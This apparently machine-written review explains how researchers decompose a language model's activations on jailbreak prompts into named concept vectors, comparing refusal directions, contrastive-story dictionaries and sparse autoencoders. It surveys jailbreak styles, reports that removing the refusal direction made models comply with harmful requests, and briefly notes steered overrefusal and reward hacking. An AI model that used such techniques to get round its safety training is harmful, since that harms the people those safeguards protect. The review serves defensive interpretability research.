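# Interpreting adversarial prompts as combinations of known concepts

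## What is being decomposed, and into what?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Developers who turn one into a chat assistant train it to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. This training mostly works when someone asks plainly, but other wordings can get past it. An adversarial prompt is an input that a person has written, or a search program has optimised, to make a model behave against its training. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

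The wording of a jailbreak often gives little idea of why it worked. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, therefore look at the vectors (ordered lists of numbers, typically a few thousand long) that the model computes while it processes the prompt. In one approach, they write such a vector as a sum of other vectors whose meanings they already know, for example some amount of "deception", some of "fiction" and some of "refusal". Papers that use this approach differ in which vector they decompose and in what they mean by finding a concept in it, often without comment.

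### Kinds of jailbreak

Role-play prompts tell the model to adopt a persona that supposedly has no restrictions. Framing prompts place the request in a hypothetical, fictional or educational scenario. Encoding attacks disguise the request with a cipher, altered spelling or another language. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses Across Seven Large Language Models* (2026) says these attacks test whether a model recognises harmful intent behind obscured syntax. An optimised suffix is a string that an automated search finds and appends to the request. The best-known search method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), usually produces suffixes that look like gibberish. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) adds attacks that unfold over several turns or split a request into parts, and concludes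 that jailbreaks are hard to characterise as a single prompt pattern.

The usual explanation of why such prompts work is based on how models are trained. *Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two failure modes. In the first, competing objectives, a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to avoid harm. In the second, mismatched generalisation, the model can understand and answer some requests in forms where it never learned to refuse, because its safety training covered a far narrower range of text than the rest of its training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called this pair a prominent hypothesis and described the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

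Neither failure mode identifies what changed inside the model when a particular prompt succeeded. A reader can at least guess from the text of a role-play prompt, but the text of a GCG suffix gives no clues. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) cites this opacity as the reason for studying how suffixes work inside the model.

### Three vectors with one name

Papers in this area say they interpret "embeddings", and the word has three meanings.

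The oldest thing to be decomposed is a token's input vector, or embedding. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each. The token "bank" gets the same vector in every sentence, so these embeddings cannot show how an attack affects the meaning of a request.

An activation is the vector a model holds at one token position and one layer. It starts as the input vector, and each layer adds an output that it computes partly from information at earlier tokens (attention) and partly by further processing at that position. The running total is called the residual stream. Kumar and Ahuja use "token embeddings" to mean these intermediate vectors, as do most studies that decompose jailbreaks.

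The last meaning is the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a whole text into one vector for comparison with other texts. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) uses an encoder to turn each prompt into 1,024 numbers, compares them with the vectors of 13,811 known jailbreak prompts, and flags the prompt if its nearest neighbour is close enough. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a classifier on top of a fine-tuned encoder sorts the WildGuardMix dataset with about 94% accuracy. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) breaks the output of a search engine's encoder into named concepts. SpLiCE, a method that *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes, does the same for CLIP, a model that encodes images and text into one space. An encoder's vector can show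 which other texts a prompt resembles, but the attacked model never uses that vector to produce its reply. Researchers therefore need the attacked model's own activations to explain why it complied.

A prompt has one activation per token at every layer, and most studies use the last one before the reply begins. In the transformers behind current chat models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the final positions have access to the whole prompt. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last position. Chat templates also add the same few tokens after the user's text in every request, so a plain request and its jailbroken version end in identical tokens, and researchers can compare them position by position.

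These template tokens contribute to refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three models harmful requests with and without the tokens that normally follow. Without them, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3. Some of the refusal therefore seems to form only after the user's text has ended, which supports reading the model's activations at these tokens.

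Reading at the last position is still a convention. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads one model at the last token and another model four tokens earlier. Zhao and colleagues take a second reading at the end of the user's text, before the template. *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features* (2026) reads whichever tokens in the prompt align with the concept in question, and Kumar and Ahuja search over all positions from the start of the request. Two papers can therefore disagree about a jailbreak's representation simply because they read different positions.

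### Concepts as directions

An activation can be written as a sum of concepts only if concepts can be added. The usual basis for this is the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors, where researchers noticed in 2013 that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector changed a word from male to female.

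The linear representation hypothesis is less settled than its popularity suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as transformers arranging the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, since finding a direction for sentiment in one model doesn't show whether another represents deception as a direction. The survey lists dozens of papers that adopt the weak version as a working assumption to justify their tools. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family".

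A decomposition needs only the weak version, provided it holds for the concepts in use, in that model and at that layer. The concepts must also be the right ones. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe, which reads a property from activations as a weighted sum, could tell black from white stones with only 62–75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% when the categories were "mine" and "yours". The network did represent the board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by colour, which the researchers had tried first. Any entry in a dictionary of human concepts could likewise miss a linear representation by describing it in the wrong terms.

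Given the assumption, the decomposition itself is one line:

h = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ + r

Here h is the activation. Each v is a concept vector, a direction that stands for a concept people can name, and together these vectors form the dictionary. Each w is a weight, the number that multiplies its concept vector. The remainder r is the part of h that the chosen vectors do not reconstruct. In *PaCE*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) write activations in this form with a dictionary of 40,000 concepts. In their example, an activation for "red apple" splits into a "red" part and an "apple" part. When they edit an activation, they put the remainder back unchanged because it may hold useful information that no concept vector in the dictionary covers, such as grammar.

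This decomposition is an interpretation because its vectors have names. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also decomposes the activations of jailbreak prompts, into 20 factors that are computed mathematically. Those factors help separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, but they have no names.

### Scoring, reconstructing, comparing

Papers use the phrase "reading concepts" for three different calculations. Two of them, taking an activation's dot product with each concept vector and finding the weights that reconstruct the activation from those vectors, can give different results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the vectors for "red" and "apple" were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap somewhat. The activation (2, 0) is twice "red" and nothing else. Its dot products with "red" and "apple" are 2 and 1.2, but the weights that reconstruct it are 2 and 0.

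Those dot products are projection readouts. A readout measures how far an activation points towards one concept, using either the dot product or the cosine (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one). Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, compute readouts for 1,036 pairs of opposites such as honesty and deception. The score for one concept does not depend on which others are on the list, so it is easy to compute and to compare between studies. However, an absent concept can score above zero, as with the 1.2 for "apple" in an activation with no apple in it. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large projection may come from a nearby or correlated direction, and they treat a readout as evidence for a concept rather than proof that it is active.

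Reconstruction fits all the concepts together to find the mixture that best matches the activation, then measures the remainder. In the example, "red" accounts for the whole activation, so "apple" gets a weight of zero. A weakness of this method is that each weight depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary. If "red" had been left out, the best fit would give "apple" a weight of 1.2, and only a large remainder would suggest that a concept was missing. When there are more concept vectors than dimensions, infinitely many mixtures also match the activation exactly, so researchers need a rule for choosing one.

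Both calculations describe a whole activation, most of which reflects the topic, the language and the template rather than the attack. The third calculation subtracts the activation for the plain request from the activation for the request with the attack, which leaves what the attack changed. Scherbakov and colleagues do a simple version for GCG suffixes, measuring how much each cosine changes when they add the suffix. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) builds one difference vector for each type of jailbreak. Kumar and Ahuja also compare the jailbreak with the refused original, but they look for a short list of differences that are enough to restore the refusal.

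With dot products, describing the difference between two activations gives the same result as describing each activation and subtracting. With cosines, the results can differ somewhat, because a cosine divides by the length of the activation and the attack may change that length. They can differ greatly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn their own dictionary from activations and whose entries researchers label afterwards. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, fed an SAE a difference vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The two strongest entries had values of 95.04 and 36.34. When they fed it a vector of zeros, the same entries had nearly the same values, 89.06 and 35.94.

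The SAE's output mostly reflected its own built-in offsets. These offsets cancel components that all activations share, but subtraction had already removed those components. An SAE also cannot assign the negative weights that a difference needs to show that a concept decreased. In the corrigibility contrast, 51.2% of the entries active on either side were stronger on the subtracted side. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing each activation before subtracting, which introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one. Their vector came from multiple-choice questions, not jailbreaks, but the arithmetic would be the same.

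Any comparison also needs a fair baseline, since adding any text changes the model's activations. For a suffix, researchers can append a random string of the same length and measure the change, but a role-play prompt has no equally obvious control.

### A dictionary with one entry

The field's best-known result uses the simplest possible dictionary, a single vector. Nina Panickssery proposed in 2023 that refusal might have its own linear direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They repeated this at every layer and every template position after the request, then kept the candidate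 vector that best suppressed refusal when removed and best caused it when added, with little other effect on the model.

In the notation above, with v as this vector scaled to length one, the decomposition is h = wv + r, where w is the dot product of v and h. Scoring and reconstruction give the same weight here because there is only one entry. To remove refusal, Arditi and colleagues dropped wv and kept r at all layers and positions. The models then answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous.

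That is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal in those models, but weaker evidence about what the direction means. Arditi and colleagues call "refusal direction" a functional description and allow that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not represent anything easy to name. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* follows the same procedure but contrasts refused prompts with non-refused ones, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones as in the original, which may produce a different vector.

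A dictionary with a single entry, refusal, explains little about how jailbreaks work. A successful jailbreak is by definition one that the model did not refuse, so a low refusal score nearly restates the fact to be explained. Role-play and gibberish could both lower the score through quite different mechanisms. Kumar and Ahuja make this their main criticism of earlier work. They argue that different strategies may strengthen or suppress different concepts, and that a strategy that works for violent requests may fail for cyberattacks. Luo and colleagues arrived at larger dictionaries while working on controlling model behaviour. Concept vectors overlap, so deleting one direction can also remove harmless concepts, and an undesirable behaviour may involve several concepts.

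A single vector does not fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. Other groups, whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found cones of directions that can each control refusal, and a direction for harmfulness that is separate from refusal.

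Finding vectors that match the concepts they are named after is harder than making room for more of them. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the number of features a model can store as directions and still read out linearly can grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

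## Where do the known concept vectors come from?

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction using only harmful and harmless instructions, which already existed in large numbers. Most concepts don't have ready-made examples. For instance, there is no large collection of matched texts about people who give in to gradual pressure and people who resist it, even though a jailbreak could work by shifting that concept. Researchers who want a larger dictionary of concept vectors have had language models write the examples, started from a list of frequent words, or trained a network to find recurring directions in activations and named them afterwards. How much a reader can trust the names depends on the method.

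### Pairs of contrasting stories

The refusal direction is a difference-in-means vector: the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on another. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, so the method works best when they differ only in the concept. Collecting matched texts by hand is slow, which limited the method to a few concepts at a time.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues avoided the manual work in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) by computing emotion vectors from synthetic stories. Scherbakov and colleagues credit them with the method and extend it to 1,036 concepts that matter for AI safety. Their collection, Feature Stories, ranges from personality traits and political values to bugs in code. It includes fourteen entries on patterns of prompt attack and eight on jailbreak personas.

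Every entry pairs a concept with its antagonist. The researchers wrote a sentence or two of guidance for each pair, with help from language models. For "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", the guidance contrasts an agent that works towards the intended objective with one that exploits the reward system to get credit without achieving the goal. A generator model then invented a situation and wrote one story for each side, keeping the characters and circumstances the same. It wrote in five languages (English, Mandarin Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German) and ten genres, including diaries, news reports and fables, with ten situations for each combination. That makes 500 stories per side, and a second generator model wrote another 500 per side. The full collection has 2,072,000 stories and cost about $500, or 48 cents per concept pair.

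To turn the stories into vectors, Scherbakov and colleagues ran them through the model under study and recorded the residual stream at each layer. They skipped the first 50 tokens of every story, averaged the activations over the remaining tokens, and then averaged over stories:

v = μ(concept) − μ(antagonist)

Here μ(concept) is the average for the 1,000 stories on the concept's side, and μ(antagonist) is the average for the 1,000 on the other side. The researchers did this for the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors describe an average token in the middle of a story, but the researchers read jailbreaks at the last template token before the reply. This assumes that a concept has the same direction in both places.

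A concept vector's meaning depends on what the concept is contrasted with. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues compared each emotion with the average of all the others, most of which are negative. Scherbakov and colleagues object that a calm vector made this way mostly points from unpleasant to pleasant. Subtracting anxious stories from calm ones instead gives a direction that runs from anxiety to calm.

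In a simplified example, each activation has two numbers, one for pleasantness and one for energy. Calm is at (1, 0), excitement at (1, 2) and misery at (−1, 0). Calm minus excitement is (0, −2), a drop in energy with no change in pleasantness. Calm minus misery is (2, 0), a rise in pleasantness with no change in energy. Either vector could be labelled "calm", but a prompt that made the activation more energetic and equally pleasant would lower its score on the first vector and leave its score on the second unchanged. A concept's name alone therefore doesn't identify its vector, so readers of a decomposition also need to know which contrast produced it.

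If a generator writes the calm stories and the anxious stories independently, they may also differ in topic, tone or plot, and those differences end up in the vector. Writing both from the same situation removes most of these differences.

### Testing the story vectors

Scherbakov and colleagues first checked whether the vectors could sort stories that weren't used to build them. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen concept story scores higher than a randomly chosen antagonist story, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With eight stories per side, the median AUROC was 0.81–0.93, depending on the model, but two vectors for the same pair, built from separate sets of eight stories, had a cosine of only 0.39–0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC rose to 0.985–0.997 and the cosine to 0.91–0.93. Vectors built from separate halves of the full set of 1,000 had a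 cosine of 0.994–0.995.

Many different directions can separate the same two groups of stories, so accurate sorting doesn't show that a direction is the right one. This hardly matters for a detector, but it is a serious problem for a decomposition, because an error in one concept vector also changes the weights of the vectors that overlap with it.

Some error remains however many stories are used. Vectors built from one generator's stories sorted the other generator's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993. But the two generators' vectors had a median cosine of only about 0.87, well below the agreement between random halves of the mixed collection. Part of each vector seems to reflect how a particular model writes about the concept. Using two generators averages this out somewhat, but averaging wouldn't remove any habits they share.

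The vectors might also capture vocabulary rather than concepts. In the English stories about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories where someone admits the error and in none where someone hides it. Scherbakov and colleagues built a classifier using only the words and word pairs in each story. It separated the two sets of stories with a median AUROC of 0.986, so nearly perfect sorting is no evidence that a vector captures more than word choice.

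To test this, the researchers took ten pairs, replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", and recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The cosine fell to 0.91 for "universalism" and 0.78 for "utilitarian push", while replacing 60 other words left every cosine at 0.98 or above. Most of these vectors evidently don't come from a handful of giveaway words. However, ten pairs out of 1,036 is a small sample, and the masked stories still contain many less distinctive words.

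Tests on text that people wrote are more informative. Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages of web text for tokens that pointed strongly towards either side of each pair. They kept the 128 highest-scoring texts for each side and had another language model judge whether the highlighted words expressed the intended concept. In each of the three model families, every pair had at least one confirmed example, and between 920 and 953 pairs had 64 or more.

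One confirmed example among so many top candidates is a low bar. Across the whole test, the judge confirmed a passage in 49% to 54% of the texts on which the vectors scored highest. Some of the misses may have occurred only because ordinary chats and web pages contain few examples of a rare concept. The pairs with the fewest confirmed examples concerned specialised code and adversarial safety behaviour, and studies of jailbreaks rely most on the safety pairs.

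The researchers also steered the models by adding each vector to the activations while a model answered neutral prompts. Asked about Mondays, Llama 3.1 8B called them "a fresh start" when steered towards optimism and the most dreaded day of the week when steered towards pessimism. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for staying on the prompt's topic and for fluency. The researchers combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. At the best layer and strength, the combined scores averaged 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.18 for Gemma 2 9B.

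Steering gives better evidence than sorting, because a vector that only tracked vocabulary would be less likely to change what an answer argues. In a test on 20 pairs with Qwen3-8B, steering at the strongest setting also raised the share of words typical of the target concept from 1.87% to 3.99%, but this increase correlated only modestly with steering scores (rank correlation 0.36). Strong steering also damaged the text. At the strongest setting, 47% of Qwen's answers were highly repetitive when steered towards the antagonist, compared with 1.9% of Gemma's.

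### A vocabulary of frequent words

Feature Stories can only contain concepts that someone thought to list. Luo and colleagues instead took the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English, and treated each one as a concept. GPT-4 wrote about 30 short scenarios for each word, using facts retrieved from Wikipedia to vary them. The resulting dataset, PaCE-1M, has over 1.2 million scenarios.

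Luo and colleagues put each scenario into a template that names the concept and asks the model to consider it in that scenario. They recorded the activation at the last token, subtracted activations for scenarios about other concepts, and scaled each difference to length one. The concept vector is the first principal direction of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. They repeated this at every layer they wanted to edit.

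Concept names describe their vectors less precisely in PaCE-1M than in the paired stories of Feature Stories. PaCE-1M's template contains the concept's name, so a vector may partly encode the presence of that word. In a typical Feature Stories pair, neither story names its own side. PaCE-1M also contrasts each word with a sample of the rest of the vocabulary instead of a chosen opposite. Unlike other emotions, these other words are not mostly negative, so the vector for "calm" need not simply represent pleasantness. It may still include everything else that distinguishes "calm" from an average word, such as being about a feeling.

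Words with several meanings are also difficult, because the scenarios for "kill" could mix murder with killing time, and one vector would have to cover both. Luo and colleagues argue that a large dictionary helps. An activation about killing time will lie closer to "spend" and "time", so a method that uses as few entries as possible will select those instead of "kill". They support this with reasoning rather than an experiment, and acknowledge that some concepts may need several vectors.

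Their direct evidence for the names is how the vectors are arranged. "College", "university" and "institute" lie close together, countries form a separate cluster from cities, and the neighbours of "love" include "affection" and "friendship". These clusters show that the vectors aren't noise, but not whether an individual vector tracks its concept in ordinary text, which the search through chats and web pages tested for Feature Stories.

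The two dictionaries also suit different questions about jailbreaks. When Luo and colleagues looked for entries to remove from harmful responses, one cluster they picked included "murder", "bomb" and "tyranny". Such words mostly describe the subject of a request. A jailbreak often keeps the subject and changes how the model treats it, which a single frequent word rarely captures. Feature Stories has entries that describe conduct directly, such as "resisting crescendo escalation", with the antagonist "yielding to gradual harmful framing". However, people chose these entries with known attacks in mind, so some may score highly on a jailbreak partly because their stories are about jailbreaks.

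Both dictionaries contain far fewer independent directions than names. Luo and colleagues used the 10,000 most frequent words in their experiments, but an activation in the larger of their two models has only 5,120 numbers, so many of the vectors must be combinations of others. Feature Stories has fewer entries than its models have dimensions, but its vectors still overlap heavily. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference. Scherbakov and colleagues found that six shared directions account for 64% of the total squared length of all 1,036 vectors, and 46 account for 90%.

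The largest shared direction runs roughly from bad to good, with exploitation at one end and earning trust at the other. An attack that only moved the activation along this direction would change the scores of hundreds of concepts at once, and a list of the biggest changes could look like a detailed explanation. Scherbakov and colleagues reply that neighbouring vectors are still distinct, because every concept's distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated error in its own direction. The vectors for warmth and empathy therefore differ, but a projection readout for one will usually rise with the other.

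### Dictionaries that a network learns

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because a language model's individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so reading them one by one does not reveal its concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual design, which has two steps. An encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the activation:

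z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The network learns the two W's, which are tables of numbers, and the b's, which are fixed offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a vector in activation space. These columns are the concept vectors in the decomposition, the entries of z are the weights, and h − ĥ is the remainder. The offset b_dec is an extra term that is the same for every activation. The offsets and ReLU cause the two problems that Mayne and colleagues found with difference vectors.

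Training uses activations from large amounts of text and minimises a combined penalty:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of z, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how strongly training pushes them toward zero. A passage usually involves few of all possible concepts, so the hope is that a network limited to a few entries at a time will give each entry one clear meaning. A common variant, TopK, drops the second part and keeps only the K largest entries of z. In an SAE, z is much longer than the activation. For a model with a few thousand dimensions, it can have tens of thousands of entries or more.

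At this stage the entries have no names. To label one, researchers give a language model some texts on which the entry is high and some on which it is low, and ask what the high ones share. To test the proposed label, they can have a model mark which new texts contain the concept and compare those marks with the entry's values. Early SAEs had entries with labels such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". Anthropic found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that brought up the bridge in every response.

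Labels of this kind summarise the texts on which an entry is strong, so they are less informative about weak values and about cases the entry misses. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2025) lists both as known problems: small values often don't seem interpretable, and entries that look interpretable have many false negatives. If an entry labelled "deception" is zero on a jailbreak, that is therefore weak evidence that the model represents no deception.

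### Do SAEs suit known concepts?

Researchers hoped SAEs would provide a dictionary of everything a model represents, without anyone having to write examples. Several groups have since compared SAEs with simpler methods on concepts they chose beforehand, and the SAEs usually performed worse.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the benchmark starts from 500 concepts and uses synthetic texts that do or don't contain each one. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE, including logistic regression (a standard way to train a linear probe) and asking a language model. Prompting and fine-tuning both beat the SAE in the steering test, but neither produces a vector that could be used to decompose an activation. The difference-in-means vector is the relevant alternative for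 that purpose, and Scherbakov and colleagues cite *AxBench* as evidence that such vectors can beat SAE entries at both detection and steering.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader detection test with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on activations from Gemma 2 9B and another on the SAE's entries for the same activations. They also tested little data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, conditions in which an SAE's tidier features might help. The SAE classifier did not do better overall in any of them. It sometimes did better on individual datasets, but combinations of methods that included SAEs did not consistently beat combinations without them. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report repeatedly seeing promising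 SAE results disappear once they found a strong enough baseline.

The Google DeepMind test is the most relevant to jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts, then tested them on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. They expected a probe built from a few interpretable SAE entries to be less likely to learn accidental patterns. But probes trained directly on the activations were nearly perfect, and the SAE probes did worse. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

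These comparisons measure detection rather than explanation. A probe that detects harmful intent shows that the information is in the activation, but not what else the jailbreak changed. An SAE could be a slightly worse detector and still give a more useful description. One reason for the gap is that a probe on SAE entries has only the information that survives the SAE's reconstruction, as Peng and colleagues point out.

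Other experiments raise doubts about the descriptions themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs in which either the encoder or the decoder was left at random values and only the rest was trained. These half-random SAEs scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones at detecting concepts with five entries at a time. A version that allowed small adjustments to random decoder vectors preserved the language model's predictions about as well as a fully trained SAE, and sometimes better. Since decoder vectors are the dictionary, good scores on such tests can't show that training found the model's own concepts. Four of the six researchers behind this critique also worked on Feature Stories, the proposed alternative.

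Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting values between training runs. In SAEs with about 131,000 entries, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries appeared in both runs. TopK SAEs were less consistent than those with the λ penalty. The entries that don't recur may still be meaningful, since each run could find a different subset of a larger set of real features. But two groups using SAEs that differ only in their starting values could decompose the same jailbreak into different lists of concepts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

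Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that SAEs were tested on the wrong task. In all of these tests, researchers name a concept and then use a method to detect or steer it. SAEs have done better when the task is to find the concepts, such as what makes people click on news headlines or which concepts a model represents during addition. Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that a researcher couldn't have specified beforehand.

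Jailbreak research needs both. A difference-in-means vector with a clear opposite is the better-tested tool for questions about a known concept, such as whether a prompt weakened the model's representation of harm. Finding out what a suffix changed is an open-ended problem. A fixed dictionary can only describe the change using concepts already on its list, and these may be the wrong ones, as they were at first for the Othello network.

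In the most direct reply on known concepts, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label entries, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. This suggests the SAE already contained useful directions, but earlier work had picked or labelled the wrong ones. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, also found that steering selected SAE entries protected four models from jailbreaks better than steering with an ordinary difference of means.

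Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal, and their result narrows the dispute more than it reverses it. Supervision requires labelled examples of a concept, and anyone who has those could also subtract two averages. An SAE saves the most work when nobody knows which examples to collect. Researchers could use one to find a candidate concept in a puzzling jailbreak, then write contrasting stories for that concept and check whether the resulting vector shows the same change.

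## How are the weights calculated?

Once researchers have a dictionary of concepts, they still need a rule that turns an activation into one number per concept. They use several such rules, which can produce different explanations of the same activation even with the same dictionary.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the dictionary contained "fiction", v₁ = (1, 0), and "deception", v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length one, and their cosine is 0.6. A jailbreak that hides a request inside a story might produce this activation:

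h = 2v₁ + 1v₂ = (2.6, 0.8)

The correct weights are 2 for fiction and 1 for deception. In a real model nobody knows the correct weights, so a method has to find them from h and the concept vectors alone.

### Projection readouts

The simplest method takes the dot product of h with each concept vector. Fiction scores 2.6 and deception scores 2.2, so both scores are too high, and deception's is more than twice its true weight. Writing h out as its two parts shows where the excess comes from:

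h·v₂ = 2(v₁·v₂) + 1(v₂·v₂) = 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 2.2

Only 1 of the 2.2 comes from deception. The other 1.2 comes from fiction, because its vector overlaps with deception's. In general, a concept's score is its own weight plus every other concept's weight multiplied by the cosine between that concept's vector and its own. If all the vectors were perpendicular, scores would equal weights.

The overlap also affects comparisons between prompts. If a second jailbreak had more fiction but the same amount of deception (h = 3v₁ + 1v₂), deception's score would rise from 2.2 to 2.8. A list of the concepts that changed most would then include deception, even though its weight stayed at 1.

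Scherbakov and colleagues use the cosine instead of the dot product, which gives 0.96 for fiction and 0.81 for deception. A positive cosine points towards the concept and a negative one towards its antagonist. Cosines for different concepts can have different averages and spreads, so the researchers usually standardise them before comparing concepts:

z = (c − μ) / σ

Here c is the cosine, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over a reference set. When they study a coding agent, for instance, the reference set is every token the agent generated in that session. For GCG suffixes they skip standardisation and compare raw cosines of activations averaged over groups of prompts. Ranking concepts by raw change may favour those whose cosines vary a lot anyway. Standardising would correct for that, but it wouldn't remove the overlap between concepts.

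### Least squares

Least squares fits all the weights together. It looks for the weights w that make the remainder as short as possible:

minimise ‖h − Dw‖²

D is a table with one concept vector per column, so Dw is the weighted sum of the concept vectors. In the example, only deception contributes to the second number of h, so 0.8w₂ = 0.8 and w₂ = 1. The first number then gives w₁ + 0.6 = 2.6, so w₁ = 2. Both weights are correct, and Dw equals h exactly.

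When no concept vector is a combination of the others, the solution has a formula:

w = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀh

In the least-squares formula, Dᵀh is the list of projection readouts. DᵀD contains the dot products between the concept vectors, and multiplying by its inverse corrects the readouts for overlap between the concepts.

The correction matters when researchers want to delete a concept. Subtracting deception's full readout from h leaves 2v₁ − 1.2v₂, which has a negative amount of deception, while subtracting its weight leaves only the fiction, 2v₁. Luo and colleagues call the first orthogonal projection and the second oblique projection, and they based PaCE on the second. They show that the two are identical if the dictionary contains only the concepts to be deleted and the fit has no further constraints. Oblique projection gives the better edit here only because the dictionary also includes fiction,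 which nobody wants to delete.

### More concepts than dimensions

We now add a third concept, "pretence", with v₃ = (0.8, 0.6). It lies between the other two, with a cosine of 0.8 to fiction and 0.96 to deception. Real dictionaries contain pairs almost this similar, such as warmth and empathy in Feature Stories.

The new vector is a mixture of the old ones: v₃ = 0.35v₁ + 0.75v₂. Pretence can therefore replace some fiction and deception without changing h. For any number t,

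h = (2 − 0.35t)v₁ + (1 − 0.75t)v₂ + t·v₃

Setting t to 0 gives the original answer, 2 fiction and 1 deception. Setting it to 4/3 gives 1.53 fiction, 1.33 pretence and no deception. Setting it to 5.71 gives 5.71 pretence, −3.29 deception and no fiction. All three reproduce h exactly, so a safety researcher can't use the size of the remainder to determine which is right. The researcher would conclude from the first that the model represents something deceptive about the prompt, but from the second that it represents a story and some harmless make-believe.

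*Beyond SAEs* (2026) has a measure that can quantify this disagreement. The paper uses it to compare the weights at different positions in an image or text. The calculation is to rescale each set of weights, add up the absolute differences and halve the total. The result is 0 for identical weights and 1 for no overlap. By this measure, the first two explanations of h differ by 0.47.

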